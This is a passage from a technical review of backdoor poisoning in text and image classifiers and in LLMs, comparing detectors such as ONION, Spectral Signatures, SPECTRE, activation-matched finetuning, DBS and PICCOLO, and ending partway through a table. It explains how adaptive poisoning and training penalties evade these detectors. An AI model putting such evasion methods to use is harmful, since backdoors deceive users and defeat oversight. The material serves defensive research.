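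Any understatement is limited because ASR cannot exceed 100%. The syntactic trigger already reaches 98.0% on film reviews with ONION running, so a better attack could gain at most two points, compared with 25 for the weakest SynGhost result on IMDB. For ONION as published, on short texts, the measured result is therefore close to the worst case. A more thorough attacker would gain more by reaching the same ASR with, for instance, fewer poisoned examples or a less unusual sentence structure.

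### What the triggers cost the attacker

Models learn triggers made of syntax or style less readily than trigger words. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes such triggers as stealthier but less effective than word-level ones, and the poisoning rates in *Hidden Killer* fit that description. Its attack poisoned 20% of BERT's training set, and 30% when the model would later be trained further on clean data. Few attackers who can only poison data control that much of someone else's training set.

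Style triggers also lowered clean accuracy more than rare-word triggers did. On film reviews, BERT's clean accuracy was 91.7% without a backdoor, 90.6% with a rare-word backdoor and 88.6% with a style backdoor. The style attack's main results also assume a supply-chain attacker, because the attack adds a second training objective that helps the model recognise the style. Without that objective, ASR on film reviews was 92.2% instead of 94.7%, so an attacker who could only poison data would lose fairly little.

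A more serious drawback is that effective triggers tend to be unusual. *Hidden Killer* compared six sentence structures on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. The most common, found in 32% of the training sentences, had an ASR of 88.9%. The rarest, found in 0.01%, had an ASR of 96.9% and left clean accuracy almost four points higher, and the attack uses this one. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences, so the structure appears in about one of them before the attack and in nearly 1,400 at a poisoning rate of 20%. Anyone who parsed the training set and counted structures would notice the increase.

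Someone who downloads a finished model can't make that count, which is one reason the attack suits a supply-chain attacker better. Even then, every triggered input must still have the unusual structure. A filter that looked for rare structures instead of rare words might catch such inputs, but it would also flag some clean sentences.

Styles follow the same pattern. The biblical style, which BERT distinguished most easily from ordinary reviews, gave the highest ASR, while the tweet style, which was hardest to distinguish, reached only 72.3%. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that distinctive styles may work better but are easier to spot as outliers, although an attacker can look for a compromise. Perfectly formed sentences also stand out in a dataset where most people write carelessly, yet a perplexity filter would rate them as especially unsuspicious. The annotators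 who missed so many triggers were checking one sentence at a time for signs of machine editing, and someone looking for a repeated structure or style might have done much better.

### How much of the ASR comes from the trigger

Rewriting a sentence can change its meaning. If a negative review becomes positive when rewritten as scripture, a model that labels it positive is correct, but the test counts this as a successful attack. The rewritten text may also be so unlike the training data that an ordinary model misclassifies it.

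Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* by giving the triggered test sentences to unpoisoned models. They propose subtracting an unpoisoned model's ASR from the backdoored model's, and call the result the attack success rate difference. The table shows it for BERT.

| Trigger (text, BERT) | Dataset | ASR, model without a backdoor | ASR, backdoored model | Difference in points |
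|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Film reviews | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Syntactic | Film reviews | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Syntactic | Offensive language | 3.8% | 99.2% | 95.4 |
| Syntactic | News topics | 6.0% | 99.9% | 93.9 |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Biblical style | Hate speech | 89.6% | 90.7% | 1.1 |
| Biblical style | News topics | 83.3% | 97.6% | 14.4 |

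The syntactic backdoors are real, though a little weaker than their results on film reviews suggested. The style backdoors account for only a small part of their reported attack success rate. On hate speech, a model with no backdoor gave the attacker's answer almost as often as a backdoored one.

Shen and colleagues found both expected causes in film reviews rewritten as poetry. Some of the rewritten sentences actually had the sentiment the attacker wanted, and a perplexity test classified 21.1% of the sentences as unlike the training data. Measuring the perplexity of a whole sentence therefore detects some style-triggered text that deleting single words misses.

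*Mind the Style of Text!* provides separate evidence that style transfer can change a text's correct label. The paper also used style transfer to make adversarial examples for models with no backdoor, and human judges found that only 49.5% of 200 such examples from film reviews had kept their original sentiment. The attack selected examples that changed the classifier's answer, so sentences whose meaning had changed were bound to be over-represented. The share of sentences with changed sentiment could be much lower among ordinary style-triggered sentences.

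The exact differences should be read with some caution. For BERT with the syntactic and biblical triggers, all but one of the backdoored-model ASRs that Shen and colleagues list match the 2021 papers to the second decimal place, so they may have copied those figures instead of measuring them again. The exception looks like a copying error. For the syntactic trigger on news topics, they give 94.09%, which is *Hidden Killer*'s clean accuracy. Its ASR was 99.92%, the figure used in the table above. Shen and colleagues' results with ONION are also almost identical to their results with no defence, so they can't serve as an independent test of the filter.

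The correction does matter for judging ONION, because no filter that removes triggers can restore a sentiment that the rewriting changed. ONION could therefore have lowered the biblical trigger's ASR by at most about 15 points on film reviews and about one point on hate speech, so its failure to do so is weak evidence against it. *Hidden Killer* provides much stronger evidence, since ONION could have lowered the syntactic trigger's ASR by between 73 and 95 points but lowered it by at most 2.3.

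### Paraphrase and substitution defences

If the trigger is the way a sentence is written, a defender can rewrite the sentence before the model sees it. *Hidden Killer* tests two filters that do this. Back-translation translates each input into Chinese and back into English. Syntactic rewriting uses the attack's own paraphrasing system to put every input into one very common sentence structure. The table gives the results on film reviews.

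| Defence (text, BERT) | Rare-word ASR | Syntactic ASR | Clean accuracy, syntactic backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.2% | 90.9% |
| ONION | 40.3% | 98.0% | 89.8% |
| Back-translation | 49.9% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| Syntactic rewriting | 58.3% | 62.0% | 79.3% |

Back-translation lowered the syntactic trigger's ASR by less than seven points and clean accuracy by more than ten. Syntactic rewriting was far more effective against the trigger, but with a similar loss of clean accuracy, and Qi and colleagues consider neither filter practical. In contrast, *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that the two defences achieved "ideal results", which is hard to reconcile with a remaining ASR of 91.6%.

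Some of the 62% ASR left after syntactic rewriting comes from ordinary classification errors rather than the backdoor. With that defence in place, the model misclassified about a fifth of ordinary reviews, and the triggered reviews had been paraphrased twice. *Hidden Killer* doesn't give the ASR of a model without a backdoor under the same treatment, so we can't tell how much of the 62% the trigger still caused. Today's language models would probably preserve meaning better when paraphrasing, but they would also help attackers. Cheng and colleagues expect them to make syntactic triggers stealthier.

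Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, change a sentence's content but keep its structure, because a syntactic backdoor does not depend on what the sentence is about. Their filter keeps function words, punctuation and rare words, because a trigger is likely to be among them. It replaces the other words with words of the same grammatical type that the model associates with a different label, then compares the model's predictions for the original and altered sentences.

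A model should change its label for a clean review when positive words are replaced with negative ones. The filter flags a sentence if the model keeps the same label with high confidence through repeated random substitutions. In one example, a backdoored model still labeled a review positive after substitution added words such as "anger" and "sucks". The defender needs some clean training text and the model's output probabilities, but not its activations or weights, so this is an input filter.

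Li and colleagues tested the method in BERT and DistilBERT on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. They report that it works against both syntactic and inserted-word triggers. Because it deletes nothing from the text that the model finally classifies, it avoids the loss of meaning that paraphrasing causes. A false alarm still leaves the user without an answer, however.

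Shen and colleagues instead intervene during training, so only a defender who trains the model can use their method, Trigger Breaker. It blends the internal representations of pairs of training examples and also trains on sentences with their words in random order, which is meant to make the model less likely to learn a sentence structure. For BERT on film reviews, it cut the syntactic trigger's success rate difference from 72.7 to 17.7 points, while clean accuracy stayed at 90.5%.

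These results are less well established than ONION's failure, because the attacks were designed before the defences. *Hidden Killer* designed syntactic rewriting to block its own attack and then tested it against that attack unchanged, so only the defence was adaptive. Shen and colleagues also used the two 2021 attacks as published, and Li and colleagues tested against existing syntactic and insertion attacks.

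Each defence relies on an assumption that a new attack could target. Syntactic rewriting converts every input into one fixed structure. *Hidden Killer* tested six structures as triggers, and this one, the most common of the six, had an ASR of 88.9%. If a backdoor used that structure as its trigger, the defence would add the trigger to inputs that lacked it. A defender could reduce this risk by varying the target structure. Token substitution assumes that the trigger lies outside the words that carry meaning, but style depends partly on word choice, so substitution may destroy a style trigger and make the sentence look clean. The dual-trigger attack uses both a sentence structure and the subjunctive mood as triggers, so a paraphraser that removes one might leave the other.

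Until someone runs attacks like these, syntactic rewriting's 36-point reduction on film reviews is a static result. ONION's 0.2-point reduction was measured against a trigger chosen to get around word filters, so ranking the two by these numbers would be a one-sided test, even though both are input filters.

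## Activation clustering and poisoning that makes activations overlap

A backdoored model has to treat a sentence with a syntactic trigger differently from other sentences, even though the sentence contains no odd word for a filter to delete. That difference must show up somewhere in the model's activations, where several model inspectors look for it. These inspectors did very well against static attacks on image classifiers, and the best of them removed nearly all of the poison. Xiangyu Qi's group at Princeton (not the team behind ONION) then designed poisoned data that makes the difference hard to find, and the same inspector removed almost none of it.

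### Why a backdoor splits a class in two

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of trucks and labels them "deer". A classifier trained on them classifies both real deer and trucks with the trigger as "deer". However, a real deer activates deer features, while a truck with the trigger activates truck features and trigger features, and the trigger features outweigh the rest. Chen and colleagues based activation clustering on this difference.

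Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, add that training amplifies the trigger's signal in the network's later layers, because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label. In the raw image, a small trigger is lost among the natural differences between images. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels found the poison with an F1 score of 15.8%, whereas clustering the activations scored almost 100%.

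A trigger can almost completely determine a backdoored model's output. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) pasted a trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class in a traffic-sign dataset, and the backdoored models gave at least 98.7% of them the attacker's label. Qi and colleagues suggest that such a model has in effect learned two nearly unrelated tasks, ordinary classification and a shortcut for the trigger. If so, nothing in training pushes the model to represent real deer and triggered images labeled "deer" alike.

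### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues look for the single direction in which a class varies most. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records a late layer's activations for every training example. Within each class, the defender subtracts the average activations from each example's and applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions of variation. If v is the top direction, h_i the activations of example i and h̄ the class average, the example's outlier score is

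τ_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from scratch. The defender deletes 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples the class might contain, so they have to guess that maximum in advance and will lose some clean examples even when the method catches every poisoned example.

The poison affects v because it adds variance. If a share ε of the class is poison and the averages of the poisoned and clean groups lie a distance D apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. When that is large enough, v turns towards the line. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups, with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side of some cut-off, whenever

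D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At 10% poison, a gap of about 7.7σ is enough. At 3%, the guarantee needs about 14σ. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but scarcer poison has to stand out more.

Their tests used CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark to a class of 5,000. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main settings. In the worst setting, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining cut ASR from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained without poisoned images. A defender therefore only needs to remove enough poisoned images that the model doesn't learn the backdoor from the rest.

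The method is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) to federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data.

### Activation Clustering and the silhouette score

Chen and colleagues look for two groups instead of one direction in the activations of the model's last hidden layer, taking one class at a time. Distances become less informative when each example has many activations, so they first use independent component analysis to reduce each example's activations to ten numbers. They then run k-means with two clusters, which places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps.

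Chen and colleagues found that the best way to tell a poisoned split from a clean one was to retrain the model without the suspect cluster and then classify that cluster with the new model. The new model mostly gives clean examples their original label, but it tends to classify poisoned stop signs labelled "speed limit" as stop signs. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, but a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

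The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. The example's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the groups' score is the average over all examples. It runs from −1 to 1, with values near 1 for tight, distant groups and values around 0 or below for groups that overlap. The next table uses invented activations of a single neuron for three clean and two poisoned examples. In the overlapping case, both poisoned values are 7 lower.

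| Example | Value, separate groups | a | b | s | Value, overlapping groups | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1.5 | 9 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean | 2 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.79 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 7 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Poisoned | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0.78 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.80** | | | | **−0.15** |

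Real scores are much closer together. Across ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, Chen and colleagues found scores of 0.07 to 0.11 without poison and 0.09 to 0.33 with it. They suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, which would have missed the poisoned class of warning signs, because that class scored 0.09 with or without poison.

Chen and colleagues calculate the score on the clusters that k-means finds, because a defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Qi and colleagues calculate it on the true poisoned and clean groups, which only the experimenter knows. Qi and colleagues' scores measure how well an attack hides the poisoned examples, and a defender can't compare them with Chen and colleagues' threshold.

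### What SCAn and SPECTRE add

Activation Clustering examines each class on its own, while SCAn, by Tang and colleagues, uses all the classes together. SCAn treats an image's activations as the sum of an identity, which the whole class shares, and a variation such as lighting or pose, which follows the same distribution in every class. It estimates both parts, then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether two identities fit a class much better than one. The defender needs a small clean dataset. The assumption about variation suits faces and traffic signs better than classes whose members differ in unrelated ways.

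Tang and colleagues designed SCAn after finding an attack, TaCT, that defeats simpler methods. TaCT's trigger works only on images from chosen classes, so the model has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, and the poisoned activations move closer to the clean ones. SCAn detects TaCT by comparing the poisoned class with the others. But TaCT came before SCAn, so it is a static attack against SCAn.

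*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) fixes a different weakness. Spectral Signatures scores examples along the direction in which a class's activations vary most, and that direction may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that 3% of the class is poison, shifted by 5 in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 1.7, but the variance in the first is 100. Spectral Signatures therefore scores every example along the first direction, where the poison looks ordinary.

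SPECTRE whitens the activations, meaning it rescales them so that the clean data varies equally in every direction. In the example, the second direction then has the largest variance, which makes the poison easier to detect. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the clean data's average and spread with robust statistics, which tolerate a limited share of corrupted data.

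SPECTRE's final score combines an example's projection on the top direction with its overall distance from the centre, because each measure fails in some cases. In a test with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a one-pixel trigger, filtering by the top direction alone left 118 poisoned images in the data, filtering by distance alone left three, and filtering by the combined score left none. Hayase and colleagues also found that Spectral Signatures failed against a one-pixel trigger when the class contained between 64 and 256 poisoned images. It removed clean images instead, and the retrained model had a higher ASR than a model with no defence.

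### Poison that overlaps with clean data

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks for an attacker who can only poison the training data. Some training images that carry the trigger keep their true labels, so the model can't learn that the trigger alone decides the class. The triggers also vary among the training images and are weaker there than when the attacker uses the backdoor, which scatters the poisoned activations and recovers some of the ASR lost by keeping true labels.

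The experiments used a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled poison samples, about 3% of the target class. Each result is an average over three runs. The comparison attacks were BadNets, Blend, TaCT and three others, all static. Of the two new attacks, Adaptive-Blend mixes the same picture as Blend faintly into the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. Without a defence, Adaptive-Blend had an attack success rate of 76.5% and Adaptive-Patch had one of 97.5%. Clean accuracy was within half a point of the 92.0% reached by a model trained on clean data.

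| Defence (images, CIFAR-10) | Poison removed, six older attacks | Poison removed, Adaptive-Blend | Poison removed, Adaptive-Patch | ASR after cleansing, Adaptive-Blend | ASR after cleansing, Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
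| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the poison against Blend and cut ASR to 5.7%. Against Adaptive-Blend, which uses the same trigger picture, it removed 6.9% and left ASR at 69.0%. Adaptive-Patch reduced SPECTRE's detection rate to zero, so SPECTRE's worst case in this set-up is also zero, and nearly all of its static score was what the second section called an untested drop. The silhouette scores are consistent with these results, at 0.26 to 0.47 for the six older attacks, 0.11 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.09 for Adaptive-Patch.

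The zeros for Activation Clustering are weaker evidence, because it also removed none of the poison from the static Blend attack. Chen and colleagues had poisoned between 10% and 33% of a class, and k-means probably has trouble isolating poison that makes up only 3%. When Qi and colleagues doubled Blend's poison to 300 images, clustering removed 85.3% of it. Qi and colleagues also used the cluster-size check instead of the retraining test that Chen and colleagues recommend. A more careful version might have scored higher on the older attacks, but it could hardly have helped where the clusters didn't separate the poison.

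The share of poison removed also does not reliably predict how much of the backdoor remains. Spectral Signatures removed about 63% of the poison from both TaCT and ISSBA, an attack whose trigger differs from image to image. Retraining then cut ISSBA's ASR to 1.1% but left TaCT's at 96.4%.

The comparison was reasonably fair to the defences. Where the usual random flips and crops of training images might affect a defence, Qi and colleagues trained models with and without them and reported the defence's better result. The adaptive attacks altered more images than the older ones, counting those that kept their true labels, so the researchers also tested every older attack with 300 altered images. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the mislabelled ones. When they used Adaptive-Patch's triggers without the altered images that kept their true labels, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison, so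 the unusual patches alone don't explain the evasion.

Results on other datasets and models are less consistent. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE removed all of the poison from two static attacks and none from their adaptive versions, much as on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it also removed none of the adaptive poison, but it missed three of the four older attacks as well, so adaptation can't fully explain the failure. Spectral Signatures, which along with Activation Clustering is the oldest and simplest of the group, removed 43.0% and 74.4% of the adaptive poison on GTSRB, but it also discarded between 18% and 25% of the clean images. On CIFAR-10, when the model was a VGG-16, a larger network, Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the adaptive poison, while the other three defenses removed none.

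### What concealment costs the attacker

Adding correctly labelled images with the trigger conceals the poison better but weakens the attack, because each one trains the model not to associate the trigger with the attacker's target label. The table shows results for Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, with the number of mislabelled poison images fixed at 150.

| Share of triggered images with true labels | ASR without a defence | Poison SPECTRE removed | ASR after SPECTRE |
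|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| As in the main results | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Highest tested | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The last row's ASR is higher after cleansing than before, presumably because retrained models vary. An attacker who expects no defence would choose the first row. One who expects SPECTRE would accept a 12.5-point drop in undefended ASR to raise the defended ASR from 9.1% to 69.0%. Slightly stronger concealment left an ASR of 78.2% after SPECTRE, so the main results aren't quite the worst case for the defender.

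The amount of poison limits the attacker more. With 50 mislabelled images, Adaptive-Blend had an ASR of 18.1%. As the number rose towards 1,000, the inspectors began to find the poison again, because the model learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labelled images. The attacker therefore has to keep the number of mislabelled images within a range. Someone who supplies a known part of the data could do this fairly reliably, but someone who leaves poisoned pictures online for others to collect might miss the range, because they can't be sure how many will end up in a training set.

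### A difference that only an oracle can find

The adaptive attacks left some difference between poisoned and clean activations, though far less than the older attacks did. Qi and colleagues found this with an oracle test. They gave a support vector machine labels showing which images were poisoned and used it to fit the flat boundary that best separates the two groups.

A boundary fitted with knowledge of which images are poisoned shows that a separating direction exists, but this doesn't help the four defences. A defender has to find that direction without knowing which images are poisoned, in a class where about 97% of them are clean. Spectral Signatures takes the direction of greatest variation, and k-means takes the split that makes its two clusters tightest. Ordinary differences between images can determine both the direction and the split. SPECTRE corrects for ordinary variation, but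 the poison must still distort the whitened data enough to stand out. SPECTRE's detection rates of 6.9% and 0% show that the poison mostly didn't.

The oracle view may also exaggerate the remaining separation. Each image has 64 activations in this layer, and there were only 150 poisoned images, so a boundary fitted to these images and displayed on the same images would probably show some separation by chance.

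A future defence might exploit the remaining difference, perhaps by learning from a few known examples of poison. But the difference may not last, since Qi and colleagues note that attackers who control the whole training process have already made the two groups indistinguishable.

### Activations in language models

All four of these inspectors need the training data, but newer methods for language models work from the finished model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare clean and backdoored versions of the same models on identical triggered prompts. The autoencoder rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them inactive at any time. Backdoors with different triggers and behaviours shifted several of the same features, and a classifier trained on one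 backdoor also recognised prompts that triggered others.

If backdoors share features, one detector can cover many of them, but attackers also know which features to avoid. There is some sign that attackers might be able to avoid them. Suppressing the most effective shared feature cut the attack success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96% when researchers installed it by fine-tuning, but by only 42% when they installed it by editing the model's weights.

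Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need no example of a backdoor at all. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs other prompts through both models and adds up the differences over all layers l:

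s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l(x), h_l(x)))

r_l(x) and h_l(x) are the copy's and the suspect's activations on the last token of prompt x, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, so activations that point in the same direction add nothing to the score. A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy never learned.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all eight, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, where 1.645 marks the top 5%. A real defender wouldn't have prompts with the trigger, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of general prompts. One model replied with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, which would give an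 auditor a useful lead.

That kind of lead depends on the trigger having a meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, and they don't expect general prompts to reveal an arbitrary string that a model has memorised. For two models with such triggers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things such as bombs and cyberattacks, which pointed to tampering with the models' refusals but not to the trigger.

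They also attacked their own defence. Their supply-chain attacker adds a training penalty that keeps the backdoored model's activations close to the clean model's. They applied this penalty to the Harry Potter backdoor over two sets of prompts, at three strengths for each set. The scores and ranks are for the group of prompts that mention Harry Potter.

| Penalty (text, 7-billion-parameter model) | Backdoor activates when triggered | Score in standard deviations | Rank among 518 groups |
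|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.24 | 1 |
| First prompt set, weak | 43% | 3.12 | 9 |
| First prompt set, medium | 44% | 2.94 | 14 |
| First prompt set, strong | 35% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Second prompt set, weak | 48% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Second prompt set, medium | 31% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Second prompt set, strong | 13% | 0.91 | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the backdoor hard to learn and that an attacker can't suppress the signal without losing the behaviour. The table clearly supports the first claim, but it supports the second less clearly because the signal fell too. In the run with the 48% activation rate, which is enough for an attacker who can try twice, the score was just under the 1.645 threshold. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups, the shortlist the paper uses as a measure, would have missed this group in five of the six attacked models,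 though another group near the trigger might still have appeared.

Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. It covers only one backdoor and one kind of penalty, so it can't show whether hiding a backdoor really conflicts with making it work or whether this penalty is just a poor way to hide one. Activation clustering also once looked hard to evade. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around it because they expected an attacker to have to craft images whose activations matched the target class without knowing the training settings. Qi and colleagues evaded it by leaving some of the labels unchanged.

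An outside team would bring its own idea of how to hide a backdoor. It could test several backdoors, including some with arbitrary triggers, and report the highest activation rate at which nothing near the trigger reaches the auditor's shortlist. It should also run the method on clean models. Every suspect in the main results had a backdoor or some other unusual behaviour, so the false-alarm rate can't be estimated from those results. About 26 of the 518 groups will fall in the top 5% for any model, so an auditor needs to know how the top of the list differs between clean and backdoored models.

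## Weight classifiers and trigger search under changed training

Unlike activation clustering, weight classifiers and trigger inversion don't need the suspect model's training set. Both found most of the backdoored language models in a standard benchmark. They missed far more when researchers kept ordinary triggers and changed only the intensity of training on the poisoned data.

### How a weight classifier works

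*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) used a weight classifier that had won a public backdoor-detection contest. To build it, the defender trains 100 models for the task, 50 of them with backdoors. The defender then records the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer of each model, which reduces more than 100 million weights to a short list of features.

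A random forest, a set of small decision trees that vote on whether a model has a backdoor, was trained on 80 of the 100 models and tuned on the other 20. A tree might check whether the largest weight in the ninth layer exceeds some value, and then whether the weights in the third layer vary more than usual. Each tree made at most three such checks in a row for one dataset and only one for the other.

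The classifier doesn't run the suspect model on any text, so in principle it can detect a backdoor with any kind of trigger. But it relies on the attacker having trained the suspect model in roughly the way the defender trained the 100 examples.

### How trigger inversion works

Trigger inversion needs some clean, labelled text and a guess at the attacker's target label. With few labels, the defender can simply try each in turn. For a suspected target label y*, the search looks for the candidate trigger t that minimises

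L(t) = E[ −log p(y* | x ⊕ t) ]

where x ⊕ t is a clean text x with t inserted, p is the probability the model gives to y*, and E is the average over clean texts whose true label is not y*. If the model gives the target label a probability of 0.95 every time, the loss is about 0.05. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. The defender flags the model if the lowest loss found for any label is below a threshold. The method assumes that a clean model has no short text that reliably produces one label, so that even its best candidate keeps a fairly high loss.

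A search for an image trigger can adjust each pixel a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. Words can't be adjusted this way, because there is nothing halfway between "plot" and "film". A search can instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, but it may end at a point that matches no word. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes a model whose trigger was "immensity". A search over embeddings found a point with an ASR of 100%, but the nearest real word, "lankan", had an ASR of 25%.

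DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, starts with a blend of every token in the model's vocabulary and gradually forces the blend towards a single token. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.) Token j gets the share

α_j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k / λ)

The search adjusts the scores w, while the temperature λ controls how even the shares are. For example, if three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.25, the first token would have 98%.

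A high temperature makes the search easy but tends to produce meaningless blends of tokens, while a low one produces real tokens but leaves the search stuck on bad ones. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and lowers it only while the loss stays small. A real trigger should have a very small loss at every temperature, so a rising loss indicates that the search is stuck. DBS then raises the temperature again and adds random noise to the scores.

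PICCOLO searches over whole words instead of tokens. "Immensity" consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity", and another search that treated each token separately found "im", "van" and "duty". PICCOLO blends about 7,000 common words, so the three tokens of "immensity" gain or lose weight together.

PICCOLO also doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. One TrojAI model had a seven-word trigger ending in "judgements belief", and no single word or pair of words from it had a high ASR. PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any likely trigger word. For each word, it fits a linear classifier, with weight vector θ, that predicts from the model's summary of a sentence whether the word is present. It then measures how much each number in that summary affects the target label, which gives an importance vector I. The word's score is the dot product θ · I, which is large when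 the model's decision depends on the same numbers that indicate the word's presence. "Belief" scored 193 in the backdoored model, above the threshold of 170, while the top score in a clean model was 119. Without this check, PICCOLO's accuracy on one TrojAI test set fell from 91% to 77%.

### What the developers' own tests found

DBS and PICCOLO both seemed able to detect models backdoored with the syntactic trigger from *Hidden Killer*, a sentence structure that ONION could not remove. On film reviews, DBS correctly classified 95% of 40 models, half of which were backdoored. PICCOLO scored at least 90% on each of six combinations of model and dataset.

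This is surprising at first, because L(t) describes text inserted into a sentence and a sentence structure isn't an insertion. Liu and colleagues found that the attack's rewritten sentences often begin with phrases such as "when you". These phrases are far more common in the poisoned data than in clean data, so the model associates them with the target label. The search finds words that tend to accompany the structure, not the structure itself.

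These were static results. The DBS figure is also somewhat generous, because Shen, Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for the syntactic attack and 1 for another attack, where the losses of clean and backdoored models were closer together. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose one threshold in advance.

The DBS paper also tests an adaptive attack that keeps the training loss on triggered inputs from falling below a chosen floor. With no floor, DBS correctly classified 95% of sentiment models and the attack's ASR was 99%. A moderate floor reduced both to 85%, and a high floor reduced them to 65% and 53%. The paper concludes that an attacker would find it hard to keep both a high ASR and a loss large enough to evade detection. Each result comes from only ten backdoored and ten clean models.

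Liu and colleagues attacked PICCOLO by choosing trigger words outside its dictionary. PICCOLO detected 53% to 58% of the backdoored models, compared with 85% to 87% when its dictionary was large enough to include the triggers. In another attack, they planted several triggers at once and trained the model to respond to each through different parts of the model's sentence summary. This hardly helped the attacker, as PICCOLO still detected at least 88% of the backdoored models.

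### Changing only how the backdoor is trained

Yan and colleagues first checked all three detectors on round 9 of TrojAI, using 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored.

| Detector (text, TrojAI round 9) | Backdoored models caught | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% |
| DBS | 69% | 83% |
| Weight classifier | 69% | 100% |

Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored models from RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on film reviews and hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, an ordinary sentence and the syntactic trigger. Including the syntactic trigger makes the study unusually useful here, because most evidence about that trigger comes from tests of input filters, while this study tested model inspectors on it and also changed the attack.

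Each backdoor was trained at three intensities. Default training used typical settings, and weaker training used less poison and smaller updates. Both stopped once the backdoor worked well enough. Stronger training used larger updates and continued long after the model had learned the backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% at all three intensities. The attack success rate was between 74% and 98% for default and weaker training, and between 75% and 100% for stronger training.

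The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught under default, weaker and stronger training, in that order.

| Dataset and trigger (text, RoBERTa-base) | DBS | PICCOLO | Weight classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, word | 100 / 100 / 90 | 95 / 50 / 100 | 100 / 60 / 0 |
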